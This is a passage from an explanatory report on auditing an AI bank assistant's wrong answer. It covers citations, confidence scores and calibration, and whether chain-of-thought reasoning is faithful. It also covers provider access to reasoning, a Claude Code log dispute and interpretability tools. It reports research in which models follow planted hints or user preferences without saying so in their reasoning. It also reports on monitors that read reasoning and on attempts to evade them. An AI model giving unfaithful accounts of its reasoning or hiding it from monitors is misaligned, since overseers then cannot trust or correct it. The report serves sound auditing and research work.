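- How-provenance describes the way the rows combined, in this case loan × (tariff + leaflet). The multiplication sign means that the query needs both parts, and the plus sign means that either part is enough.

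An auditor can see from the last expression, without any experiment, that the result would still be produced if the tariff row were removed, but not if the loan record were. A database can work out such an expression because every operation in a query follows exact rules, but nobody can read one directly from a language model's calculation.

A citation is closest to where-provenance, since it points to where the statement can supposedly be found. Faizan and Alharthi compare their removal test to how-provenance, but removing one document at a time recovers only part of it. The test would find the loan record but miss both copies of the fee.

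### Answers from the model's training

A retrieval log does not show when an answer comes from the model's training. Asking the question again without any documents can show whether the model is able to answer from memory, but not whether it did so when the documents were there. In an experiment with its own influence score, *Quantifying Document Impact in RAG-LLMs* (2026) found that the model could answer some of the questions without any documents.

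In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) test whether a model's answer comes from the retrieved passages or from its training. They found a value, usually a year, that appeared in both the model's answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked again. When the edited passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, the model repeated that date, so it was following the context. In another case, the passages gave 1866 for the start of the Seljuk Empire, but the model gave the true date, 1037, and still cited two of the passages.

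In six models with up to 14 billion weights, 1.2 to 15.7 per cent of the claims tested came from the model's memory rather than the retrieved passages. The four larger models still cited a source for 89 to 100 per cent of these claims, about the same share as for claims that followed the passages. A citation therefore did not show that the model had used the source.

The measured rate of answers from memory depends on the details of the test. In an early version, Abbas and colleagues forgot to edit the passages' titles, so a model could still find the true year there, which roughly doubled the apparent rate. For one model, the rate also rose with the size of the change, from 4.6 per cent when the false year was two to five years from the true one to 16.3 per cent when it was more than a century away. A model that rejects an absurd date may be using its knowledge sensibly, so the smaller changes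 probably give a better estimate for ordinary use.

Abbas and colleagues also checked whether removal tests could pick out the claims that came from memory. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, removing one passage at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67, and ContextCite, which they tried on one model, scored 0.51. The best methods compared the probability of the disputed value with and without the passages and averaged 0.79. Even these mainly detected whether the model could produce the value from memory. One model could produce the right value without any passages for 220 of the claims, but when given an edited passage, it followed the passage for 191 of those.

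The bank could test its disputed answer by substitution. It would change "free" to "2 per cent" in the saved copy of last year's tariff, and in the leaflet if that was also in the context, then run the model again. If the assistant quoted a fee of 2 per cent, the original answer very probably came from those documents. If it still said there was no fee, the auditor would have to look for a copy that the edit had missed, or conclude that the model was relying on its training.

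## What a stored confidence score means

The bank may also have stored a number labelled "confidence" with its answer. Such a number is hard to interpret without knowing where it came from. For example, the confidence field in Egami and Hamasaki's published sample record contains a "mean" of −0.4548 with no explanation. According to their paper, this number comes from the logarithms of the token probabilities. It corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.63 per token, but a reader couldn't work that out from the record alone.

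### Five numbers with one label

The probability of the words comes from the run. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole text. This product is tiny for a long text, so software often averages the logarithms of the token probabilities instead, as in Egami and Hamasaki's record.

A stated percentage is part of the model's output. When the operator asks the model to add how likely its answer is to be right, the model generates "90%" in the same way as any other text. Hume (2026) points out in *Jev’s Architecture Unmasked* that a model's probability of producing the words "90% confident" does not establish a 90 per cent probability of being right.

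Agreement is the share of repeated runs that give the same answer. When the bank ran its saved context 50 times and got "no fee" 35 times, the agreement was 70 per cent. Someone has to decide which answers count as the same, since "no fee" and "free of charge" differ only in wording.

A checker is a separate program that scores an answer after the model produces it. Cleanlab offers one that scores the trustworthiness of another model's answers, including those based on a web search. The bank could also use a decision model, a newer kind of model that chooses among fixed options and returns a probability for each. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, lists decision models from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others. In OpenAI's version, a developer can supply a condition, such as "the passages support this answer", and get back an estimated probability that it is true, according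 to *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

Retrieval similarity measures how close a question and a passage are in meaning. If q and d are the lists of numbers that represent them, a common measure is

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|).

This number measures how closely a document matches the question. The software calculates it before the model generates the answer, so it doesn't measure confidence in that answer. Last year's tariff and the current one have almost the same wording, so they might score 0.87 and 0.86 against the customer's question, although only one gives the correct fee.

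| Number | Calculation | Availability to a company that rents a model |
|---|---|---|
| Word probability | Product or average over the chosen tokens | Often unavailable |
| Stated percentage | Text that the model generates on request | Any chat model |
| Agreement | Share of repeated runs with the same answer | Any model, at the cost of extra runs |
| Checker's score | Depends on the checker | Sold separately |
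| Retrieval similarity | Comparison of question and passage | From the company's own search software |

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, give the missing word probabilities as a reason for testing stated percentages, which they can request from any model.

Some products combine several measures into one confidence score. In Adjudon's "confidence engine", similarity to past decisions with known outcomes counts for 30 per cent of the score, and "decision entropy", a measure of how clearly the chosen option beat the alternatives, counts for another 30 per cent. Entropy is normally high when the options are nearly tied, but Adjudon's page defines it the other way round. An auditor who applied the standard meaning to a high entropy value in the record would think the options were nearly tied when one had clearly won.

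### Why the probability of the words misleads

If an answer has five words and the model gives each a probability of 0.9, the probability of the whole answer is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. A ten-word answer with the same probability per word gets about 0.35. The longer answer scores lower because it could have been worded in more ways, not because it is more likely to be false.

Suppose the model would produce "Early repayment carries no fee" with a probability of 0.35, "You can repay early for free" with 0.25 and "There is no charge" with 0.20. All three mean the same thing, so the total probability of that meaning is 0.80. A record that stored only the first sentence's probability would show 0.35, less than half of that.

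Averaging removes the penalty for length but can hide a low probability on the word that matters. In "Early repayment carries no fee", suppose "no" has a probability of 0.70 and the other four words 0.99 each. The geometric mean is about 0.92. An auditor would see a confident answer, even though the model had a 30 per cent chance of producing a different word where "no" determined whether the customer expected to pay.

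### Calibration

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the share of answers with that score that are right. Suppose the bank checks 200 answers that its software stored with a confidence of 90 per cent and finds that 150 of them, or 75 per cent, were right. The score overstates accuracy by 15 percentage points. The margin of error for 200 answers is about six points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

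Researchers often summarise such gaps as the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into bands by score, find the gap between the average score and the share right in each band, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ (answers in band / all answers) × |share right − average score|.

If the bank also had 100 answers stored at 60 per cent, and 60 of them were right, its error would be (200/300) × 0.15 + (100/300) × 0 = 0.10.

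A confidence score can be calibrated and still not help anyone find the wrong answers. If three-quarters of the bank's answers are right and the software attaches 75 per cent to every one, the calibration error is zero, but right and wrong answers have the same score. The Brier score takes this into account. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Confident right answers lower the Brier score, so it measures accuracy as well as calibration.

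### How well calibrated models are

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions in a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. On average, the models stated 88 per cent confidence and were right 79 per cent of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law-school admission test, where they got 58.6 per cent right, but mostly underconfident on easier questions about science and reading passages.

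To vary difficulty alone, Michael and colleagues asked a model to guess a person's age at death, given only their sex and an age they had already reached. The model also had to state the probability that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers compared these probabilities with US life tables. For the one-year range, the average stated confidence was 34.2 per cent, while the real probability was 9.6 per cent.

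On this task, the five models sold as reasoning models had an average calibration error of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six chat models. But the chat models included small or old ones such as Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Haiku 3, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues came closer to isolating it. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions, kept them private so that models could not have trained on them, and put each question to 15 models three times. Some questions were almost impossible to answer from knowledge, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at standard effort and 0.121 at high effort. More reasoning therefore helped up to a point, though part of the gain may have come from more right answers rather than better percentages.

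Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) scores, both 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7 per cent of the time. If it had stated 82.7 per cent for every question, it would have scored 0.143, so its percentages helped separate right answers from wrong ones. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always stating 25 per cent. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was newer than several models that beat it. Developers have released newer models since, so these figures are a poor guide to any current model.

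Reasoning made calibration worse in other experiments. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) asked three open models to work through a problem and state their confidence in the same response, and the stated confidence became less accurate. The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict, since developers may have trained newer reasoning models differently. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) still treats overconfidence in reasoning models as a problem and reports a training method that reduced it across 16 benchmarks.

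### What later training does to the scores

Developers first train a base model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. This later stage, called post-training, often damages calibration.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) examined models from four families, with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, on four sets of questions. It measured calibration on the meaning of answers rather than their exact words. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated, even some with under a billion weights, and it made little difference whether they answered in a word or a sentence. Post-training could break this calibration, and so could step-by-step reasoning on mathematics, which made even base models underconfident.

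One likely cause is how developers measure success. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess with a 20 per cent chance of being right scores 0.2 points more on average than admitting ignorance. The paper also reports that instruction-trained models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. A bank that asks its assistant to rate a reply the assistant wrote may therefore get a higher score than if it presented the reply as someone else's.

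Post-training also affects agreement. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) compared models' answers over many runs with the proportions they were supposed to produce. For the open model OLMo-2, the distance from the target was 0.236 before post-training and rose to 0.321, 0.411 and 0.442 over three later stages. A distance of 0.442 means that about 44 per cent of the answers would have to change to match the target. If a model cannot produce answers in given proportions on request, the proportions in 50 ordinary runs may be a poor measure of its uncertainty.

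The wording of the question also matters. In *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), the chat version of Llama 2 varied more between paraphrases of a question than the base version did. Llama 2 is an old model, but the result suggests that operators who measure agreement should reword the question between runs, because identical prompts can produce identical mistakes.

After post-training, the confidence percentage a model states may be more reliable than its word probabilities. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier research that reached this conclusion for instruction-trained models. This helps companies that can't get word probabilities, though they still need to test the stated percentages on their own task.

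### How often models guess

An operator might hope that a model would simply decline to answer when it didn't know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests this with factual questions from business, law, health and other fields. Its "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals),

so it leaves out the questions that a model answers correctly.

The rates for leading models differ widely. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports rates of 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, both at maximum effort. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, had the lowest rate, 4 per cent. Claude Fable 5.2 answered the most questions correctly, 79 per cent at maximum effort.

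A rate of 59 per cent does not mean that 59 per cent of a model's answers are false. Suppose one model answers 790 of 1,000 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on half of the other 210, giving 105 wrong answers. A second model answers only 400 correctly but guesses wrongly on a tenth of the other 600, giving 60 wrong answers. The second model gives 45 fewer wrong answers than the first, but also 390 fewer correct ones.

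These rates can change quickly between versions. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a drop from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort. The 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra isn't directly comparable, because the firm removed some questions from the test in October.

A guess rate is model-level metadata, so it cannot be used to distinguish the bank's wrong answer from a correct one. It also measures recall without documents, whereas the bank's assistant had a document in its context and followed it.

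A model that answers a question correctly once can still get it wrong another time. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures the share of easy questions that a model gets right every time, and the best model's share was 92.4 per cent, according to Rojas (2026) in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*. This is a strict standard, since a model that answers a question correctly 99 per cent of the time has about a 37 per cent chance of getting it right 100 times in a row.

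### Sorting answers for review

The most practical use of a confidence score is to decide which outputs a person should check. If wrong answers tend to get lower scores, reviewers who start with the lowest scores will find errors sooner. This works even if every score is too high, because reviewers use only the order of the scores.

Calibration matters once the operator sets a threshold and sends everything above it without review. In *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, Islam (2026) tested a situation similar to the bank's by having Jev, a decision model from TypeSafe, sort customers' messages into 77 types of request. When the model gave its choice a probability of 1.0, it was right 97.5 per cent of the time. When it gave 0.6 to 0.7, it was right only 44 per cent of the time. A bank that trusted those probabilities would expect about 35 errors in 100 messages in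 the 0.6 to 0.7 range and get 56.

Islam reduced the calibration error by a third with only 50 labelled messages. She used them to choose a single temperature, which rescales the probabilities much as the decoding temperature does. Rescaling doesn't change the top option, so the score becomes better calibrated while the model's accuracy stays the same.

Artificial Analysis rates decision models by how well their probabilities would serve this purpose. Each question scores

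50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²),

where p is the probability of the chosen option and c is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer at 0.9 earns 99.5 points. A wrong answer earns 37.5 at 0.5 but only 9.5 at 0.9. The firm also checks whether the probabilities hold when someone rewords a question or changes the order of the options. A score that moves from 0.9 to 0.6 when "Is there a fee?" becomes "Is repayment free?" would send the same case past review one day and to an employee the next.

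### What the score proves in a dispute

A stored score can show that someone ignored a warning. Suppose the bank's policy sends every answer below 0.70 to an employee, and the log shows that the customer's answer scored 0.55 but went out without review. The bank broke its own rule, even if the answer was correct. This works as evidence only if the bank calculated the score before it sent the reply. A percentage that the model produces during the dispute is new text, much like an explanation it gives afterwards, and cannot show what the bank knew at the time.

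A stored confidence score can't show that a particular answer was right. Even if the scores are perfectly calibrated, about 20 of every 200 answers scored at 90 per cent will be wrong, and they will have the same score as the correct ones.

In the bank's case, the wrong answer could have scored well on every measure. The old tariff stated that repayment was free, so the model would give "no fee" a high probability and most repeated runs would produce the same answer. The passage would closely match the question, and a checker that compared the answer with the passages would find full support. If the bank cited a score of 0.98 in its defence, the customer could reply with the current tariff, which sets the fee.

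### What to store with the score

OpenAI's decision model returns a probability with little explanation. Willison (2026), in *Release*, asked it whether a photograph of two pelicans contained any mammals. The result had three fields: the type of question, its name and a probability of 0.0. The zero is presumably rounded and seems right for pelicans, but it doesn't show how often such answers are wrong.

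A useful record adds the method, the version and the results of past checks on the same kind of task. For the bank's answer, an invented entry might look like this:

| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Score | 0.90 |
| Method | Separate checker; probability that the passages support the answer |
| Checker version | example-checker-2, with the full text of its instructions |
| Time of calculation | 10 June 2026, 09:41 UTC, before sending |
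| Review rule in force | Answers below 0.70 go to an employee |
| Calibration data | Loan-fee answers from May 2026, checked by staff; 150 of 200 with scores near 0.90 were right |

If the model was asked to state its confidence as a percentage, the recorded method includes the exact request. If the score measures agreement across repeated runs, the method includes the number of runs and the rule for grouping answers. The record should also include the model's version, even when a separate checker produces the score, because a new model may make different mistakes.

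The calibration data have to come from the same kind of task as the answer being scored. Suppose the bank had tested 200 answers with scores of 0.90, half about opening hours and half about loan fees. If all 100 answers about opening hours and 80 of those about fees were right, overall accuracy would be 90%. The score would look perfectly calibrated, but it would overstate the reliability of answers about fees, only 80% of which were right.

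Conditions can also change between the test and the disputed answer. If the bank's search index was up to date throughout May, the 75 per cent in the table applies to weeks when the assistant had the right tariff. On 10 June it had the wrong one, and nearly every answer about that fee would have been false, whatever its score.

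## Whether the model's written reasoning is evidence of how it reached its answer

Many current models generate reasoning text, also called a chain of thought, before they answer. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* says the company's models use this text to restate the question, try approaches and check intermediate results. OpenAI tells developers that reasoning text can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands.

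Suppose the bank's assistant generated this before its reply: "The tariff lists early repayment as free. No exception applies to this loan." An auditor might want to conclude both that the model produced these words before the answer and that they are an accurate account of what caused it.

A complete log can establish that the model wrote its reasoning before its answer, but not that the reasoning caused the answer. The model computed the answer from text that included the reasoning, but it might have given the same answer with different reasoning, or the answer might have depended on something the reasoning left out. If the bank asks the assistant a week later why it promised free repayment, the explanation doesn't even precede the answer, because the assistant generates it in a new run.

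Researchers call reasoning text faithful if it reflects the computation that led to the answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways it can be unfaithful, each of which needs its own test.

| Problem | What happens | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalisation | The answer is already settled, and the text supplies plausible grounds for it | Plant a hint that changes the answer and check whether the text mentions it |
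| Scaffolding | Generating more tokens helps the model compute, but the words don't describe the computation | Alter or delete part of the text and check whether performance drops |
| Hidden code | The choice or order of words carries information that a reader can't see | Reword the text without changing its meaning and check whether performance drops |

Davies and Bearman found no leading developer that reports results for all three.

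### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Most of the evidence comes from experiments with planted hints. A researcher asks a model a question, then asks it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the answer changes to B, the hint very probably had an effect, and the researcher checks whether the reasoning mentions it.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) used this design and found that models could follow a bias in the prompt without mentioning it in their reasoning. Anthropic's researchers applied it to reasoning models in 2025. According to a passage quoted in a Hacker News discussion, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint it had used 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time, averaged over several kinds of hint.

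*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced an open-weight model's answer, and checked both the reasoning and the answer for mentions of the hint.

| Where the hint appeared | Share of influenced answers |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

A record of the answers alone would have revealed the hint in about a third of these cases, compared with about 88 per cent for a record that included the reasoning, which is a good argument for keeping the reasoning. However, the study detected mentions by keyword, and text can mention a hint without stating that the model relied on it.

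The measured rate of faithfulness depends heavily on the grading method. In *Lie to Me* (2026), one method rated 69.7 per cent of the reasoning as faithful and another rated 82.6 per cent as faithful. For hints that tested whether a model would defer to someone's opinion, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. The figures of 25 per cent from 2025 and 88 per cent from 2026 don't show that models became more faithful, because the models, hints and graders all differed.

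*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the reasoning records a decision to tailor the answer, which is a stricter standard than mentioning the hint. In one scenario, a user asks about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the context includes evidence of the user's political views. The evidence appears in either the user's message or a tool call result, as either a plain summary or raw material such as emails.

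Their main measures are connected by a simple formula:

unrecorded adoption = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records the decision).

If 50 of 100 answers follow the user's preference and the reasoning records that decision in 20 of those 50 (0.40), then the share of all answers that follow the preference without recording the decision is 0.50 × (1 − 0.40) = 0.30.

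All 15 open-weight models recorded the decision less often when the preference came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Every model also had a higher rate of unrecorded adoption when the preference came from a tool, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed that difference by at most 7 points. Gema and colleagues also asked GPT-5.6-Luna to identify tailored answers from transcripts. Access to the reasoning detectably helped it when the preference was in the user's message, but not when it came from a tool.

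This is a problem for companies like the bank, whose assistants get much of their information from documents and tools. The size of the effect is less certain. Each scenario had versions for two opposite preferences, so a model that ignored them and simply picked a side would match about half the time. In every condition, 43 to 58 per cent of answers matched. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only cases in which the same model took no firm position without the added preference, but some matches may still be coincidence. A second grader confirmed the main pattern but found recorded decisions more often for every model.

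The newest evidence on a leading commercial model comes from its developer. For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, its actions and final answers, or everything together. In one group of tests, the reader had to judge whether an added hint had changed the answer. OpenAI scored the readers with a measure called g-mean², which is essentially

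(share of influenced answers detected) × (share of uninfluenced answers cleared).

A reader that detects 80 per cent of the influenced answers and clears 90 per cent of the others would score 0.72.

Readers of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning scored lower than readers of GPT-5.6 Sol's for most reasoning lengths, mainly because GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was shorter and sometimes almost empty. In a test on health questions, a hint shifted the answers, but the reasoning gave an "independent-looking rationale". GPT-6 Astra's final answers in that test still cited the hint more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so an auditor would want both the reasoning and the final answer. Across all the tests, readers who could see the reasoning still did substantially better than those who saw only actions and answers.

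### Tasks that need written reasoning

Reasoning text is better evidence when the model couldn't have done the task without it. A model performs a limited amount of computation for each token, so to solve a long problem it may have to write out intermediate results and use them as input. If the bank's assistant calculated the interest saved over 37 months, for instance, its reasoning might contain the balance for each month, and an auditor could check every figure.

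Emmons and colleagues defend this view in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra support it, since the model didn't seem able to hide reasoning that a task required, even when told to evade monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no evidence that the model concealed reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text.

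This defence doesn't fit the bank's disputed answer well. The model could have copied "free" from the old tariff in a single step, so the two sentences of reasoning may have contributed nothing. Models can also complete a growing number of tasks without written reasoning. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's statement that the set of tasks GPT-6 Astra can complete this way "is greatly expanded".

With an open model, the bank could test whether the reasoning mattered:

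1. Take the saved context and the reasoning, without the answer.
2. Change "lists early repayment as free" in the reasoning to "lists a fee of 2 per cent", leaving the tariff itself unchanged.
3. Let the model continue from there, several times.

If the model now usually gave a fee of 2 per cent, its answer would depend on that sentence of reasoning. If the answer was still that repayment is free, the model was probably using the tariff directly. A log of the original run can't show whether the answer depended on the content of the reasoning.

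The bank can't do this with many rented models. Anthropic requires customers to return the reasoning blocks from the latest turn unchanged. When Anthropic has hidden the text, its servers restore the original from an encrypted copy and ignore any replacement the customer writes. A simpler test would be to turn reasoning off and see whether the answer stayed the same, but Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra all reject requests to turn it off.

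### What customers receive

The largest providers don't give customers the full reasoning. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned it, while Claude 4 models return a summary. The table shows the providers' documented terms as of November 2026 for Anthropic and OpenAI and June 2026 for Google. Google's terms come from its *Gemini thinking* page, which covers the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series.

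| Provider | Full text | Summary | Encrypted reasoning | Separate count of reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Never | On request for newer models, by default for Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier | In a field called "signature" | Not described on the page |
| OpenAI | No | On request | By default if OpenAI doesn't store the response | Yes |
| Google | No | On request, but can be empty | Always | Yes |

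OpenAI doesn't return raw reasoning from the models it hosts, but its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how companies that run its open-weight models can return those models' raw reasoning to their own users.

Providers have reasons for withholding the text. Anthropic says that summaries prevent misuse. Davies and Bearman mention that competitors could train their own models on the full reasoning, and that it sometimes contains dangerous information missing from the final answer. They recommend giving access to qualified outsiders. Several developers have already shared raw reasoning with the evaluator METR under agreed terms, but an ordinary auditor at a bank would have no such arrangement.

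Anthropic uses a different model to summarize the reasoning, so the summary may also omit something important. Suppose the full reasoning at the bank included "This tariff is from last year and may have expired", but the summary was "Checked the tariff and found no fee". The auditor would miss the most important sentence. Even if the summary included it, the auditor still wouldn't know whether the original reasoning reflected how the model reached its answer.

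The same field can contain progress updates as well as reasoning. Several recent Claude models write these updates between tool calls for the person watching. When a developer requests summaries, the updates look the same as summarised reasoning, so an auditor could easily confuse the two.

The encrypted copy has some value as evidence because Anthropic can use it to verify that one of its models generated the reasoning. A bank that stored the copy would also preserve the text, but in a form that Anthropic could read and the bank couldn't. A user who looked for Claude's reasoning in his Claude Code logs found a 600-character signature and no text. His post, *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, warns readers to learn this before promising anyone an audit trail.

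### The Claude Code log analysis

In spring 2026, a user at the chipmaker AMD tried to work out from such logs whether Claude Code had begun to reason less. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* appears on GitHub under the name benvanik (2026), although InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* credits the analysis to Stella Laurenzo. Claude wrote the report from the user's data, which covers 6,852 session files from 30 January to 1 April, with 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 reasoning blocks. Only 7,146 of those blocks contained readable text, and the other 10,725 (60 per cent) were redacted.

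The tool calls provide the most direct evidence, because the logs recorded them whether or not the reasoning was visible.

| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The logs show that Claude Code's behaviour changed in this user's sessions, but they don't isolate the cause, because the user's work changed too. In February, the user ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project. In early March, the user ran five to ten or more at a time across ten projects. The percentages imply about 1,200 edits in the first period and 15,000 in the last.

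Another of the report's measures is weaker. The user's filter for phrases such as "good stopping point" fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. But the user added each phrase to the filter after seeing the model use it, so the earlier zero is not a fair comparison.

To estimate the length of the hidden reasoning, the report used the signatures. In the 7,146 blocks with readable text, the length of the signature and the length of the text had a correlation of 0.971, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The report's figures imply a conversion of roughly

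estimated text length ≈ 0.38 × signature length,

so a signature of 1,560 characters corresponds to about 590 characters of text. By this method, the median fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February and 560 in the first days of March. It was about 600 once redaction was complete.

The correlation makes the estimate plausible, but every block after 12 March was redacted, so the user couldn't check whether the correlation still held. The readable text was probably already a summary, given Anthropic's terms for Claude 4 models. Shorter text also doesn't necessarily mean worse reasoning, since a model may need less reasoning for an easier request.

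The report's dates don't fit well with its summary's claim that the redaction "correlates precisely" with the loss of quality. Redaction began on 5 March and reached 58 per cent of blocks on 8 March. The number of files read per edit had begun to fall in mid-February, and the estimated length had already fallen by two-thirds in late February, when all the text was still visible.

Boris Cherny of Anthropic's Claude Code team, who posts as bcherny, disputed the link on Hacker News. He wrote that the redaction setting was "a UI-only change" that hid the reasoning without reducing it. He added that Claude might have mistaken missing text for missing reasoning when it analysed the logs. He attributed the earlier decline to two other changes. From 9 February, the model set its own reasoning length by default, and from 3 March, the default effort was medium.

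The first of those dates fits the data closely, because the report's period of long reasoning ends on 8 February. The user replied that quality had stayed poor even with effort set to maximum and the new default turned off, and accused Anthropic of varying the amount of reasoning with the load on its servers. The user put the reduction in reasoning at about nine-tenths, but the report's estimates show about three-quarters. The report's hourly figures don't clearly support the accusation about server load. After redaction began, estimated reasoning was 18 per cent shorter outside working hours than during them, the opposite of what the user had expected.

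Anthropic confirmed in its April report that the lower effort setting and a bug that deleted earlier reasoning had made Claude Code worse. InfoQ notes that the symptoms in the log analysis closely match Anthropic's explanation, although that explanation doesn't verify every claim in the analysis. It doesn't establish that hiding the text reduced the reasoning, and the deletion bug began on 26 March, too late to explain the decline in February.

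The user asked Anthropic to report the number of reasoning tokens with each response, even when the reasoning text was hidden. With that number in the logs, the user could have measured the decline instead of estimating it from encrypted data. The number still wouldn't have shown what the model was reasoning about.

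## What access to model internals adds and where it is impractical

A model's written reasoning may leave out what determined its answer, so an auditor might ask to examine the computation itself. People who call for full transparency can mean three things: seeing the model's weights, recording its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes) during one run, or understanding how those numbers affected the output.

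### Three grades of transparency

Anyone can download the weights of an open model such as Qwen3-8B. But the weights are the same for every answer, so an auditor would also need the saved context to find the activations that produced the bank's answer.

Recording the activations takes a lot of space. Qwen3-8B has about eight billion weights in 36 layers, and each layer produces 4,096 numbers for every token. The storage needed is

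tokens × layers × numbers per layer × bytes per number.

For a 2,000-token context and a ten-token answer, at two bytes per number, this comes to 2,010 × 36 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or about 0.6 gigabytes. The text itself would take about 8 kilobytes. A bank that answered 10,000 such questions a day would store about six terabytes a day, and several times more if it also saved the calculations inside each layer.

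Storing all this is usually unnecessary, because anyone with the weights and the saved context can recompute the activations, apart from small rounding differences. For a rented model, only the developer can do this. The activation fingerprints that verifiers use to check a run are much smaller, but nobody can recover the full activations from them.

All 296 million numbers would give the auditor a complete recording of the run. But none of them has a label such as "old tariff", so the auditor still wouldn't know why the model produced "no fee".

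### Attribution graphs and features

Interpretability researchers try to work out what such numbers represent. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, therefore built a replacement for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million "features" that often correspond to recognisable concepts. For a given prompt, they traced which features affected which others on the way to the output, producing a diagram called an attribution graph.

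In one example, the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour Austin. It also showed a shortcut alongside these two steps. Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers then tested the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, it produced "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used an intermediate step that did not appear in its text.

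Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. When the method worked, the overall picture was usually clear within one to two hours, though checking it could take longer. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, each success takes four to eight hours of skilled work before any checks. Anthropic similarly describes spending a few hours per prompt on prompts of only tens of words, and the bank's context is many times longer.

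Even a successful graph captures only a small part of the computation. Lindsey and colleagues warn of a "very significant likelihood" that their method would miss a computation that mattered for safety, so an auditor who found nothing suspicious in a graph would have learned little.

A sparse autoencoder, a simpler tool, lists the features active at each token without tracing how they affected one another. At the word "free" in the old tariff, it might list features for prices, loans and the absence of a charge. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts in which it is most active. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a name can fit those texts and still describe something that only tends to accompany what the feature does.

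### Descriptions of activations in words

A method from 2026 produces whole sentences instead of lists of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model as a pair. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives one activation and generates a description of it in English. The second, the reconstructor, receives only that description and tries to recover the activation. Training rewards accurate recovery, which the researchers measure as

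1 − (squared error of the reconstruction) / (squared error of always guessing the average activation).

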